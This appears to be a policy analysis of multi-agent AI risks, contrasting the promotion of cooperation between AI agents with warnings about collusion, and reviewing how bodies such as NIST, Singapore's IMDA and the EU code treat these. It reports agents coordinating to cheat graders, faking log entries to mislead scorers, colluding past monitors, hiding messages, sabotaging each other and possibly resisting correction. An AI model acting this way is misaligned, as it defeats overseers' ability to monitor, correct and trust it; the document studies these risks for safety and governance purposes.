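Will Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, analysed both incidents in August 2026. He expects AI companies to train several agents together more often, because larger tasks need larger teams. He argues that each way of doing this has its own dangers.

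Companies already train subordinate agents to carry out the parts of a task that a lead agent assigns them. A subordinate has to accept these goals without much argument, and Anderson worries that it may then defer to any agent that sounds in charge, as the agent that received the "GO" message did. Companies also reward teams of agents for using few words and little time, so the agents may develop terse messages that people find hard to read, which could make collusion harder to detect.

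Rewarding each agent for its own contribution might make it less deferential, but it would also give it a reason to compete for credit. Suppose two agents write a program together and a grader gives more reward to whichever appears to have done more. An agent can then gain by doing better work, by claiming its partner's work, or by hiding its notes so its partner can't build on them. It can also do little and still share in the result.

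Training agents to compete may lead to worse behaviour. In Vending Bench Arena, a simulated market where agents run rival businesses, Claude began to lie, threaten rivals, form illegal cartels and refuse refunds. Anthropic attributed this to training specific to business tasks and to training that taught Claude to resist hostile agents. When it left both out of Claude Opus 4.8's training, the behaviour disappeared. This is the best evidence in Anderson's analysis for a side effect of training, although it is unclear which kind mattered because Anthropic removed both at once. Companies also can't rely on competitive training to prevent collusion, since forming a cartel may be the easiest way for a business to make money.

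Anderson warns against treating collusion as the only failure to prevent. After the summer's incidents, a developer might reasonably want agents to keep to their own tasks whatever other agents tell them. But an agent too attached to its task may fight anyone who gets in the way, as Anthropic's agents with conflicting goals did when they sabotaged one another. It may also resist people who try to correct it.

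Several steps in this analysis are speculative. The link between subordinate training and deference rests on OpenAI's explanation, and Anderson notes that outsiders did not know how much safety training the models had received. He gives no actual case of agents hiding their contributions to win credit. The idea that agents that resist other agents would also resist human correction is a prediction too.

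The incidents may also make agents seem more easily influenced by each other than they are. METR found that 533 agents were active on the message board when the attack began to spread, and over 90% of them joined in. But Anderson points out that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. Agents that had never considered cheating might have been harder to persuade.

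Anderson also speculates that if developers repeatedly shut down the groups of colluding agents they notice, the surviving groups will tend to be persistent and well hidden. OpenAI's engineers unknowingly erased an earlier message board when they rebuilt the shared service on 6 July, and two days later agents had created a new one. The main model had been in training while agents were using the earlier board, so it may have learned the habit then. This episode shows that the behaviour could survive a clean-up, but not that the clean-up made it harder to detect.

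Anderson thinks adding an AI monitor is only a partial solution. If a forbidden behaviour still earns a high reward in training, agents have a reason to learn subtler versions of it or to collude to hide it from the monitor.

### Safety that depends on AI systems not cooperating

A monitor might also collude with the agents it watches, which is a problem because many plans for controlling advanced AI rely on AI systems to check each other. Hammond and colleagues observe that a growing number of safety proposals involve several AI systems, even when their designers do not describe them that way. One system might check another's code, or two systems might argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge. These checks fail if the systems collude, so good cooperation between them is dangerous here.

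In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argued that people could safely get answers from AI systems far more capable than themselves, without trusting any single system, if they arranged the systems so that collusion would fail. In 2022, he made this case on an online forum for AI safety researchers, many of whom, he wrote, equated safety with controlling one superintelligent system.

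In effect, he wants designers to act like the prosecutor in the prisoner's dilemma, who gets the truth by keeping the suspects apart and rewarding the one who confesses. *Reframing Superintelligence* and its 2025 restatement, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, list conditions that make collusion difficult:

- The scheme needs many systems to take part, and it fails if even one of them defects.
- The systems differ in their training, knowledge and goals, and some have the job of finding fault with others.
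- They can communicate only through a few channels that the designers have chosen.
- Each makes a single decision without seeing what the others have done before.

In the lamp market, a cartel is harder to sustain when it has more shops. If n shops share the cartel's profit of $1,600 equally, each makes $1,600/n a round, while a shop that undercuts the rest makes almost $1,600 once and nothing afterwards. The agreement holds only if γ, the value of the next round's profit relative to this one's, is at least 1 − 1/n. This minimum is 0.5 for two shops and 0.9 for ten.

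The same is true of checkers, provided they are different enough. Suppose 20 systems check a piece of code, and each has a 10% chance of reporting a flaw that the others are trying to hide. If they decide independently, the probability that none of them reports it is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If they are copies that always make the same decision, the probability is 90%, the same as for a single checker.

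Critics reply that the designers are trying to outwit systems much cleverer and better at strategy than themselves. If 20 such systems could all do better by cooperating, the critics argue, they would probably find a way. They might not even need to exchange messages, because each could predict what the others would do and cooperate if it expected them to do the same.

Drexler answers that collusion is fragile under conditions that designers can easily create, and that deliberate diversity can almost guarantee that the systems' goals won't match. He thinks dismissing a promising approach "calls for something like a theorem", not general claims about what clever systems would do. He is right that his critics haven't proved collusion inevitable, but a company that wants to rely on such an arrangement needs evidence that it works, and Drexler offers an argument, not a test. In *CoopEval*, most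 models defected in one-off games, which suggests that they were not cooperating through prediction alone, but those models are much weaker than the ones this dispute is about.

The Hugging Face incident is not a fair test of Drexler's proposal, because it met almost none of his conditions. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. They shared an objective and could communicate freely and see each other's work. An agent that objected could leave, but the others carried on without it. The only condition the incident met was a large number of agents, which was not enough by itself. The incident does cast doubt on Drexler's claim that companies will naturally build systems that resist collusion, since it is often cheaper and easier to run many copies of the best available model. Anderson does agree with Drexler that a monitor should be a different model from the agents it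 watches, ideally from a different family.

Researchers who want agents to cooperate can object that Drexler's conditions would also prevent useful cooperation. In *CoopEval*, models cooperated far more when they met repeatedly and could see each other's past choices than when they made a single decision. If designers built all AI agents to Drexler's specification, the agents would form fewer cartels, but they would also arrange fewer shared vans, and more disputes would be impossible to settle.

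Withholding information about the wider plan makes an agent less able to collude, but also less able to recognise that it is helping with a crime. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group had split a spying campaign into harmless-looking tasks and given them to separate Claude agents, which carried them out.

Drexler would presumably reply to the objection about lost cooperation that his argument covers systems that propose, answer and check, not every agent in the economy. People don't need their auditors to strike deals with the firms they audit. A company could let its delivery agents negotiate while keeping its code checkers apart, so promoting cooperation is compatible with warning about collusion as long as different systems do the negotiating and the checking.

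Companies tend to use one model for many jobs, and a model that has learned to be a helpful teammate brings that training with it when it works as a checker. OpenAI's account suggests that such habits can spread to settings where nobody wants them. This disagreement probably depends mainly on how far companies can train a model to cooperate in one role and remain independent in another.

### What common safeguards may make worse

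Limiting communication between agents is the simplest safeguard, and it would have made the Hugging Face attack much harder. But it also prevents agents from agreeing on a format or warning each other of a mistake. If the tasks are hard enough, agents may look for other channels, which people are less likely to be watching. Giving agents an approved channel that people monitor might make this less likely, but nobody has shown that it does.

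OpenAI plans to train its models to distrust unauthorised instructions. This targets the right weakness, but peer influence can also do good. In Vaid's experiments, a warning from an honest agent made others much less likely to copy a cheat. An agent that learned to ignore its peers might also ignore such warnings. It would be better to train agents to consider any reasons a peer gives without treating its message as permission. OpenAI has not yet published results that show whether its training achieves this.

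The Hugging Face agents showed how identification can help a group collude. After one of them accidentally impersonated another, an agent introduced digital signatures so others could tell who had sent an order. METR counted 429 signed messages. Registering identifiers with a regulator would help investigators, but it wouldn't stop colluding agents from using them to decide whom to trust.

The effect of a shared log depends on who can read it. If agents can, they avoid repeating each other's work, but they can also copy a cheat or check whether a rival has kept to an agreed price. A log that only overseers can read avoids these problems, but agents that expect to be graded on it have a reason to alter it. METR found faked entries, all small in scale, in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. The agents had been researching ways to mislead the scorer they imagined.

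The table lists these trade-offs. "Observed" means the side effect occurred in at least one experiment or incident, and "inference" means it follows from an argument or from evidence about something similar.

| Safeguard | What it reduces | What it may worsen |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting communication | Explicit deals; the spread of cheats | Miscoordination (inference, from the format example); use of hidden channels (inference, from the rebuilt message board) |
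| Training agents to resist peer influence | Deference to a group's goals | Ignored warnings (inference, from Vaid's result); conflict and resistance to correction (inference, from Anderson's analysis) |
| Identifying agents | Impersonation; harm that nobody can trace | Trust between colluding agents (observed by METR, though its effect on the amount of collusion is an inference) |
| Logs that agents can read | Duplicated work; secret agreements | Copying of cheats (observed by Vaid); checking that rivals keep to a cartel price (inference, from Anthropic's pricing game) |
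| Logs that only overseers can read | Undetected collusion | Tampering with records (observed by METR, in agents that expected a scorer to read them) |

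## How researchers have put both messages to governments

Companies could adopt most of these safeguards on their own, but Hammond and colleagues expect them to do too little. The Cooperative AI Foundation has been making its case to officials since at least 2024, through blog posts, a long technical report, an article in the policy press, private meetings and a workshop. It has to explain why an organisation that promotes cooperation wants governments to guard against some forms of it.

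### What the foundation has asked for

In its September 2024 post on governance, the Cooperative AI Foundation mentioned collusion only once, saying that training should make agents cooperative without making them collusive. It asked for closed test environments in which several agents interact, agent identifiers and tracking tools, and ways to detect and respond to broken norms without a central authority. It described a contest it was running with Google DeepMind and several universities as a first step towards testing standards that would help identify "what comprises a cooperative agent", but it proposed no equivalent test for collusion. It also suggested that AI systems may have to supervise other AI systems as human oversight becomes harder to sustain, but did not mention that the supervisor might collude with the agents it supervises.

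Hammond and colleagues gave collusion far more prominence in their report five months later, treating it as one of the three main types of failure. They recommend that researchers measure models' cooperative capabilities and also test whether agents show dangerous abilities, such as manipulation and collusion, when they interact.

Two neighbouring passages on AI safety give the reasons for both messages. Safety researchers should work more on cooperation because faithful agents can still produce disastrous results together. Collusion would undermine many safety schemes, and very few people have studied how well those schemes would withstand it. Read together, the passages apply the messages to different situations, since agents that act for different people should be able to reach agreements, but systems that check each other should stay independent.

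The Cooperative AI Foundation's shorter texts are less clear. *New Report*, its February 2025 announcement of the same work, explains the three types of failure and asks for ways to detect how and when the risks arise. It leaves out the request to measure cooperative capabilities, so an official who read only this version would learn that agents can fail to cooperate but not that the foundation wants their ability to cooperate measured. It covers the benefits in half a sentence, which mentions automation and "more diffuse benefits to society". It also says that most of the dynamics it describes have not yet emerged.

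Some of Hammond and colleagues' suggestions to governments mainly address one of the two problems. In financial markets, reducing the smallest amount by which a price can move may weaken trading algorithms' incentive to collude, and the researchers think regulators could look for similar measures elsewhere. Development standards could caution against training methods that reward strategic behaviour and deception. A way to undo agents' actions would instead help mainly with miscoordination and escalating conflicts. The researchers also suggest subsidising access to AI, so that people with weak agents or none don't lose out. This would matter to the lamp buyers, who need agents to bargain as a group.

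In September 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation announced the memo from its workshop with Brookings, which sets out five areas for action:

- standard agent identifiers and model registries
- tests of how agents behave when they interact
- continuous monitoring, with automatic containment that works at the speed of the agents
- incident reporting
- incentives such as liability rules, insurance and procurement standards

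Collusion is discussed under tests and cooperation only under incentives, which should encourage "responsible behaviour and cooperation across the AI ecosystem". The quoted phrase could refer to cooperation between agents or between the companies that build them, and anyone drafting a procurement standard would need to know which.

The workshop brought together 40 experts. About a week after the announcement, the Cooperative AI Foundation presented the five areas at an online seminar, *When AI Agents Meet* (2026). The listed speakers included a chair of the European committee that writes technical standards for AI, so the requests were reaching people who could act on them.

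### Agents that collude and people who cooperate

In December 2025, the foundation's staff took part in the Athens Roundtable, a meeting on AI governance. The speakers included a United Nations under-secretary-general, India's High Commissioner to the UK and an adviser at the European Commission's AI Office, according to The Future Society's *2025 Athens Roundtable Report*. The foundation held a reception for the speakers at the House of Lords the evening before the meeting.

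The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI at the Athens Roundtable 2025* (2025) describes two "central strands" of the field: avoiding the risks that arise when advanced agents interact, and building AI systems and tools that help people cooperate. The second strand promotes cooperation among people rather than among AI agents.

The foundation's contributions to the private sessions were all about risk. In a session on which uses of AI governments should never accept, its staff said that several agents could create a biological threat together even if each agent's part looked harmless. They also mentioned agents that collude to manipulate users. In a session on serious incidents, they described how harm might spread through networks of agents, as a computer worm does. In both sessions, they concluded that monitoring individual models is not enough. The topics explain much of this emphasis,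 since a discussion of unacceptable risks is not a natural place to promote cooperation.

Reserving the word "cooperation" for people makes the two messages easy to tell apart, and hardly anyone objects to people cooperating. But it leaves out the foundation's argument that agents need to cooperate with each other. A diplomat who heard only this version could reasonably conclude that AI agents should interact as little as possible.

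### Ships, roads and markets

Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz (2025), who both work for the foundation, used shipping to explain the problem to European policymakers in *A Wake-Up Call for Governance of Multi-Agent AI Interactions*. They began with a car carrier on its maiden voyage from China to Europe. The ship crosses several jurisdictions and adjusts its course to the tracked routes of other ships. Large ships broadcast their identity, position and speed. The researchers wrote that AI agents, by contrast, are mostly invisible and lack the "cooperative intelligence needed to interact safely".

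The researchers based a request on each part of the analogy. Ship tracking corresponds to agent identifiers, model registries and central incident reporting. The law of the sea corresponds to international agreements, and they proposed the Council of Europe's AI treaty as a starting point. The systems that let ships communicate and settle conflicts correspond to shared infrastructure for agents. They thought Europe should take the lead, because the UK had no regulation and the situation in the US was unclear.

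The analogy works well for miscoordination, because two captains both want to avoid a collision and each is safer if they know where the other is going. It is less helpful for collusion, because openness about prices can help shipowners coordinate price rises, as in the container shipping case that Idowu and colleagues describe. Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz do warn about agents that jointly do harm, but their shipping comparison includes nothing equivalent. Their example is of apparently safe agents that carried out cyberattacks by dividing them into innocuous tasks.

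Markets are the natural analogy for the warning about collusion, because officials already accept that rival sellers should not agree on prices. The 2026 memo draws lessons from both autonomous vehicles and financial markets. Using both comparisons is probably the simplest way to explain that agents should coordinate as drivers do and compete as sellers do.

The comparisons to drivers and sellers don't fit every case, such as when one agent checks code that another wrote. The checking agent is more like an auditor, who has to work with a client's staff every day without agreeing to overlook anything.

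### "Cooperative AI" and "multi-agent risk"

With governments, the foundation now often uses terms like "multi-agent risks" and "multi-agent governance", the kind that Dafoe and colleagues rejected when they named the field. These terms avoid the odd-sounding request to regulate cooperation. The original name, "cooperative AI", also takes some explaining. In *Cooperative AI three things that confused me as a beginner*, the foundation's staff member who called cooperative capabilities dual-use wrote that people in the field had not agreed on a definition of it.

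The foundation described its policy work in terms of both risk and cooperation in 2025, which suggests that it had not renamed the work for policymakers. Tilli (2025) wrote in neighbouring sentences of *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report* that the foundation had argued for "multi-agent risk perspectives" in the consultation on the EU's code of practice for AI models, and that it was encouraged by policymakers' growing openness to "cooperative AI ideas". The table compares this post with five other dated texts.

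| Date | Text | Term in the title | Use of "cooperative AI" in the text, apart from the foundation's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Post on governance | Cooperative AI | Yes, as an approach that can help governments |
| February 2025 | Announcement of the risk report | Multi-agent risks | Only as the name of a newsletter |
| March 2025 | Tilli | Neither | Yes |
| August 2025 | Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz | Multi-agent AI interactions | They write of "cooperative intelligence" instead |
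| December 2025 | Account of the Athens Roundtable | Cooperative AI | Yes, throughout |
| September 2026 | Announcement of the Brookings memo | Multi-agent AI governance | No |

The texts don't show a lasting change of label from "cooperative AI" to "multi-agent". Marta Bieńkiewicz, who manages the Cooperative AI Foundation's policy work, wrote the first and last texts and co-wrote the article on shipping, and her titles did change in that way. But Lewis Hammond, the lead author of the 2025 risk report, moved in the opposite direction when he co-wrote the account of the Athens Roundtable. Other titles on the foundation's blog are little help, because "cooperative AI" mostly appears in them as part of a name, such as its PhD fellowship's. The 2026 seminar titles on the foundation's home page are also mixed. One in July was about cooperation through reputation, and one in November was about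 how agents persuade, deceive and coerce each other.

The foundation's wording seems to depend more on the kind of text than on the date. It tends to write "multi-agent" when it asks governments to do something and "cooperative AI" when it describes its own work. In the 2024 post, however, it made requests under the older name, "cooperative AI". None of the texts explains the choice, and six texts are too few to tell whether it is a strategy or a habit.

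The order in which the foundation presents risks and opportunities does not consistently depend on audience either. Its *Cooperative AI Summer School 2025*, written for researchers, puts the opportunities first. *What is Cooperative AI?*, the introduction to the foundation's course, puts the risks first, although its readers are also new to the research. A clearer difference is that the policy texts usually describe the benefits in less detail. The summer school summary describes how AI could replace a vote between fixed options with new solutions tailored to people's preferences. The announcements of the risk report and the Brookings memo contain no comparable example.

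The three types of failure also help the foundation make its case for cooperation in terms of risk. Miscoordination and conflict are both failures to cooperate, so a government that funds tests of conflict also learns how well agents cooperate. A security agency can support these tests without taking a position on the benefits of AI. But officials can't learn from a list of failures how valuable successful cooperation would be, which they need to know before they restrict it.

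### Requests that serve both aims

Agent identifiers appear in almost all of these policy texts. Hammond and colleagues give both reasons for them in one sentence, monitoring and trust between agents. A government can therefore start work on identifiers before it decides how much cooperation between agents it wants.

A government still has to decide who can read agents' identifiers, because identification can also help a group collude, as it did in the Hugging Face attack. A register that only investigators could search would avoid this, but it would not help honest agents find out whom they are dealing with.

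A standard for identifiers could also affect competition between companies. Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026), in *Securing AI Agent Systems*, warn that whichever design the US government chooses will become the default that every other firm has to build on. The company behind that design would gain a lasting advantage. They expect this even if the standard is voluntary, because courts may treat it as the measure of reasonable care, and insurers and government buyers may require it. The Brookings memo recommends using liability, insurance and procurement, so a government that followed all of its advice would strengthen this effect.

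The other request that serves both aims is for tests with several agents, provided the scoring is designed carefully. The games in *CoopEval* include no customers, so if a government commissioned a test with the same design for agents in a market, a successful cartel would score highest. The test would need to include buyers and count their losses separately.

### What others told the US government

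In January 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), asked the public for advice on the security of AI agents. Its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) contained one question about the "unique security threats, risks, or vulnerabilities" of multi-agent systems, but this was not among the nine questions that NIST asked people with little time to answer first. Another question was about how companies manage the risks of interactions between agents. Neither was about what agents might gain by working together, so if a response lists only threats, that is partly because of what NIST asked.

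In *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents*, Hayum, Egan and Withers (2026) came closest to the foundation's position. They work at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They wrote that agents may miscoordinate, come into conflict or secretly collude, "just as humans would", and linked to Hammond and colleagues' report. They also said that collaboration between agents is "often desirable", but that communication between them could conceal harmful plans.

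Hayum and colleagues cited one experiment in support of each message. In the first, by Piatti and colleagues, language models shared resources such as a lake of fish, and only two of the fifteen models avoided exhausting them. In the second, by Motwani and colleagues, models hid messages to each other in ordinary-looking text while equally capable systems monitored them. Hayum and colleagues then recommended separately that the government study miscoordination and conflict to develop standards for managing them, and that it study collusion to find ways of preventing it.

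They also asked for open standards on agent identity. Google's protocol for communication between agents secures the connection, they explained, but does not let an agent find out who built the other agent or which model it runs on. They also suggested that each agent carry a statement of its intentions, so that others could check its behaviour against it. This might help tell good agreements from bad ones. For example, if the statement of a lamp shop's agent covered only deliveries, a proposal about prices would stand out.

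The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI, sent a much more pessimistic submission, *NIST RFI Response*, in which Mallah (2026) treated groups of agents almost entirely as a threat. He listed tacit collusion, security compromises that spread from agent to agent, and failures that affect many agents at once because they share a model. His main example was Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where he said agents had created a "religion", hired people outside normal channels and produced new malware without any designer intending it. He called the protocols that agents use to communicate "valuable infrastructure", but immediately turned to their weaknesses.

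Mallah mainly proposed treating advanced agents as "untrusted by default" until someone has verified them. He wanted limits on how many other agents an agent may create without human approval, logs of communication between agents, and monitors that can shut agents down without waiting for a person. He also suggested that online platforms should treat swarms of agents as a form of abuse. Depending on how a platform defined a swarm, this could also cover 80 buyers' agents bargaining together for cheaper lamps. But he too asked for a reliable way to verify an agent's identity, its principal and what it is allowed to do, which honest agents would need to make deals.

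He described collusive behaviour in evaluations as part of the "baseline" from which security guidance must start. The experiments don't quite support this, because whether models colluded often depended on the set-up or the wording of an offer. But his warning that agents could coordinate in ways nobody had designed looked much stronger four months later, after the attack on Hugging Face.

The Frontier Model Forum (2026), a nonprofit that AI companies support, wrote one sentence about interaction between agents, which mentioned "new risks, as well as opportunities for defenders". It added that there was too little guidance on how multi-agent systems should interact securely, but it did not mention collusion. Its four main concerns were agents that break policy, leaks of private data, tampering with models and unsafe configuration.

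| Submission | Benefits of agents working together | Harms from agents working together | Request that could serve both aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hayum and colleagues | "Often desirable" | Secret collusion; attacks that spread between agents | Open standards for agent identity |
| Mallah | None, beyond calling communication protocols valuable | Tacit collusion; swarms; unplanned coordination | Verification of an agent's identity and principal |
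| Frontier Model Forum | "Opportunities for defenders" | "New risks", not specified | Guidance on secure interaction |

Anthropic (2026) told NIST that "the cost of error is high in both directions". It was writing about security and innovation, where the errors are too little protection and rules that slow adoption. But it also described a single-agent version of the difficulty in defining collusion. An agent with no access to the personnel system might work out employees' salaries from budget documents and job offers that it is allowed to read. Agents are useful because they can find routes their users never thought of, but whether this one is resourceful or unwanted often depends on context the agent cannot see. Anthropic therefore asked NIST for a shared vocabulary to describe such failures instead of a strict test.

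Wallsten and Oh Lam, of the Technology Policy Institute, reviewed the more than 80 substantive responses and identified ten main points, none of which was cooperation or collusion between agents. NIST's own review, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), mentions neither in its abstract. According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, respondents agreed that the greatest threat was indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. The ten points do include agent identity, which firms such as Okta and Cloudflare supported. Agent identity serves both of the researchers' aims, but it was popular in early 2026 largely for other reasons. The Cooperative AI Foundation is not on Wallsten and Oh Lam's list of respondents, but the list also omits CNAS and the Future of Life Institute, so the foundation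 may still have responded.

### The case for presenting both sides

A government that hears only about collusion is likely to restrict contact between agents, because that is the simplest remedy. In the delivery example, a channel between the two lamp shops' agents raised total surplus as long as price fixing was unlikely enough. A regulator who had heard about price fixing but not about the savings would have no reason to allow the channel, however low the risk. Hayum and colleagues similarly expect that without good security standards, adoption of agents will either stall under excessive caution or continue unchecked until a serious breach forces a correction.

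Hammond and colleagues add that pure conflict seems to be rare, while well-meaning people often get drawn into conflicts they would all rather avoid. If so, cooperation between agents could do a great deal of good. However, this argument is only about the parties to a dispute. Both parties to a price agreement also gain, so the rarity of pure conflict does not show that harmful agreements are rare.

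Governments may also want cooperative agents for their own purposes. Hammond and colleagues suggest that agents could represent people in new forms of collective decision-making, on a larger scale than meetings and consultations allow. Officials who had heard only warnings about collusion would be unlikely to fund or try this.

Honesty is another reason to give governments both messages. The foundation funds research on abilities it regards as dual-use. If it told governments only about the dangers, officials would have less reason to ask whether its own grants might contribute to them.

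### The case for warning alone

Governments don't need to promote what companies will build anyway. If Hammond and colleagues are right that developers will supply communication protocols but neglect monitoring, researchers should make the case for cooperation to companies and research funders, and talk to governments about monitoring.

Officials' attention is also limited. In the responses to NIST, collusion was barely noticeable among the many other security problems. A message that both promotes cooperation and warns about collusion is harder to remember than a warning alone, and companies that dislike regulation could quote only the part about cooperation.

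One of the two mistakes may also be harder to undo. If a rule prevents two shops from sharing a van this year, they can share one next year, but nobody can take back stolen data or a released pathogen. Mallah argues that guidelines take so long to write and adopt that they will describe outdated systems by the time they apply, so he wants the authorities to write them for the more capable agents that are coming. His default of distrust puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to use the agents, which has the practical advantage that nobody has to define collusion first. Agents that pass verification could still cooperate with each other.

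This strongly supports leading with risk when the audience is a security agency, but it gives less support for warning only about collusion. Anthropic's agents with incompatible goals sabotaged each other, which is a security problem caused by too little cooperation. Hayum and colleagues warned about both kinds of failure in about two pages, without promoting anything. A warning like theirs probably gives a regulator most of what matters in the two-sided message, as long as it also includes what would be lost by cutting off communication between agents. A research funder needs more information about the benefits, because it has to decide which cooperative abilities are worth funding.

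## Whether the two messages confused their audiences

Researchers who promote cooperation between AI agents and also warn governments about collusion could confuse their audiences in at least four ways.

The field's name, "cooperative AI", may mislead. An official might expect it to be about treaties, because "cooperation" can also refer to governments working together on AI policy. The name could equally suggest obedient AI, since a cooperative witness does what others ask. Obedience doesn't prevent collusion, because the lamp shops' agents obey their owners when they fix the price.

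People who have heard the warnings may start to call any cooperation between AI systems collusion, even when two couriers' agents are only keeping their vans out of each other's way. They may also remember collusion, because it makes a better story, and forget that agents can fail to cooperate when people want them to. Finally, they may distrust all coordination between agents, even when they don't mistake it for collusion. For example, an official could describe the couriers' agreement correctly and still ban it as a precaution.

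| Possible confusion | What would show it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| "Cooperative AI" means cooperation between states, or obedient AI | An official responds to the researchers with a plan for a treaty or for more obedient models | Officials use the term for agents that serve different principals |
| Any cooperation between AI systems is collusion | Texts use "collude" or "conspire" for harmless teamwork | Texts describe wanted and unwanted cooperation differently |
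| Collusion is the only danger | Texts by people who have heard of all three failures list only collusion | Texts list all three, with examples that fit |
| All coordination between agents is suspect | Rules restrict contact between agents whatever its purpose | Officials advise organisations on how to make agents work together |

The most direct evidence would come from an experiment with officials. Researchers could randomly give each official one of two short briefings, one that only warns about collusion and one that also explains why agents need to cooperate. They could then ask the officials to classify cases such as the price cartel and the delivery routes, and to choose between banning a communication channel and monitoring it. Random assignment matters because some officials will already have been wary of AI agents. If 30% of one group and 50% of the other would call the delivery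 routes collusion, the study would need about 93 officials in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. The Cooperative AI Foundation's workshop with Brookings brought together only 40 experts, so recruiting enough officials would probably require several governments to take part.

Official texts are a less direct source, but they are useful because several people usually have to agree on the wording and others then act on it. However, specialists write them, so the texts reveal more about the best-informed officials than about ministers or legislators. Omissions are also ambiguous, because the writers may have understood a risk but considered it outside the document's scope.

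### Singapore's "collaborative failures"

The clearest official treatment is the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) for organisations that want to use AI agents. IMDA added a section on systemic and multi-agent risks in version 1.5, which it published in May 2026 after feedback from more than 60 companies.

IMDA lists miscoordination, conflict and collusion under the heading "Collaborative failures", with an example of each. Agents miscoordinate when they work on the same task but interpret the user's intent differently. A conflict arises when a customer support agent offers refunds to settle complaints quickly and a revenue protection agent blocks the larger ones. Pricing agents from different organisations collude when they observe each other's prices and settle on higher ones, even if nobody told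 them to. IMDA adds that researchers have studied this in pricing algorithms and are now studying it in language model agents.

This is good evidence that at least one regulator did not see collusion as the whole problem. The examples also show that the categories are easy to confuse. IMDA writes that miscoordinating agents may "work towards different goals", but in Hammond and colleagues' scheme agents with different goals are in conflict. A company might even want the conflict in the refund example, because separating the person who promises money from the person who approves it is an ordinary internal control. If the support agent persuaded the other agent to lift the limit, the conflict would end, and the company might well call the result collusion.

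The heading is odd for a similar reason. Pricing agents that keep prices high have collaborated successfully, and this is a failure only from the buyers' point of view. An organisation that reads the list as advice on improving collaboration between its agents would be right about two of the three items but wrong about collusion.

IMDA describes agents working together as common and names several advantages: agents can specialise and work in parallel, and the organisation can give each one only the permissions it needs. The framework sets out three basic designs. Agents can work in sequence, each using the previous one's output; a supervisor can call on specialised agents; or agents can work at the same time and hand tasks to one another. IMDA calls this last design a "swarm", the word Mallah used when he suggested that online platforms should treat swarms as a form of abuse.

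IMDA even recommends using several agents as a safety measure for OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant agent. It advises giving each agent narrow, clearly defined rules rather than creating one all-powerful agent. But IMDA also counts interaction between agents among the factors that make harm more likely, and warns that agents which share context and memory may leak sensitive data. It says researchers are still studying how far multi-agent systems bring new kinds of risk. An organisation that follows this advice would have agents that work together within limits, which is close to what the researchers want.

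### The European Union's list of risk sources

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to comply with parts of the AI Act. The European Commission promises companies that sign it less paperwork and more legal certainty. One chapter, on safety and security, applies only to the most advanced models. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed it would cover about 5 to 15 companies.

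The final version of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* lists "model propensities", or tendencies, that companies should consider when they look for serious risks. The ninth is "'colluding' with other AI models/systems" and the tenth is "mis-coordination or conflict with other AI models/systems". A separate list of the conditions in which a model operates includes interactions with other AI systems.

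The code therefore mentions all three failures, but it gives companies little detail about them. Its glossary defines deception but not collusion. The drafters may have been somewhat uneasy about using a human word for a machine, since they put quotation marks around "colluding", "hallucinate" and "power-seeking", though not around "conflict". A company whose coding agent and checking agent have reached an agreement with each other could not tell from the code whether this counts as collusion.

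Every signatory has to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. None of these depends on agents interacting, either. The code mentions deception and power-seeking as possible causes of losing control of a model, but not collusion.

Listing collusion as a tendency of a model also has a practical drawback, because a company that tested its model alone could report in good faith that the model had no such tendency. In Vaid's experiments, agents that rarely cheated alone often cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat succeed. The separate item on interactions partly makes up for this drawback, if companies read the two lists together.

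The chapter also uses the word "cooperation", as the title of one of its guiding principles. There it refers to companies sharing methods for testing models and working with their customers, civil society and the EU's AI Office. The chapter discusses interactions between AI systems only as a source of risk, which is reasonable for a chapter about risk and isn't a sign that the drafters were confused. But an official who knew the code well could easily suppose, on first hearing the phrase "cooperative AI", that it meant cooperation between organisations.

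The first draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice had a list that contained only collusion, which fits the pattern of remembering only that risk. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which dates from December 2024, corrected this by adding miscoordination and conflict.

The second draft also made the dual-use point, noting that many of the capabilities it listed, including persuasion and long-term planning, are important for beneficial uses. It applied this point to capabilities, not to tendencies such as colluding, and the final list of capabilities does not repeat it.

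It is unclear whether the code's wording came from the researchers. The second draft appeared about two months before Hammond and colleagues published the report that made the three categories well known. The Cooperative AI Foundation took part in the consultation on the code, so its staff may have suggested adding the three terms. The drafters may also have come up with the terms themselves or taken them from someone else, since all three are ordinary words for ordinary problems. In Singapore, IMDA credits its discussion of multi-agent risks to a paper by the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation. The similar wording shows that officials in both places could distinguish the three failures, whoever they learned this from.

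### Security and interoperability in the United States

American officials used none of these terms when they asked the public about securing AI agents in January 2026. The words "collusion" and "miscoordination" do not appear in their request, and "collaboration" refers only to government working with industry and researchers. Besides the two questions on multi-agent systems already described, NIST asked how much the effectiveness of safeguards varies with factors including "use in multi-agent systems". It also asked about the parties an agent deals with, listing other AI agents last, after people, web services, machinery and login systems.

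Collusion would have fit within NIST's request. NIST distinguished attacks by outsiders from harm caused by a model that nobody has tampered with, such as one that follows the letter of its instructions but misses their purpose. Agents that pass each other the answers to a test would belong in the second category. But the request gives no example with more than one agent, and NIST's summary of it, *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, omits the multi-agent questions from its list of topics.

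This looks more like inattention than confusion. An official who had misunderstood the researchers would presumably have written something wrong about agents cooperating. The request suggests that its writers either had not heard the two messages or had not thought them important for their purpose, which was security against attacks and malfunctions.

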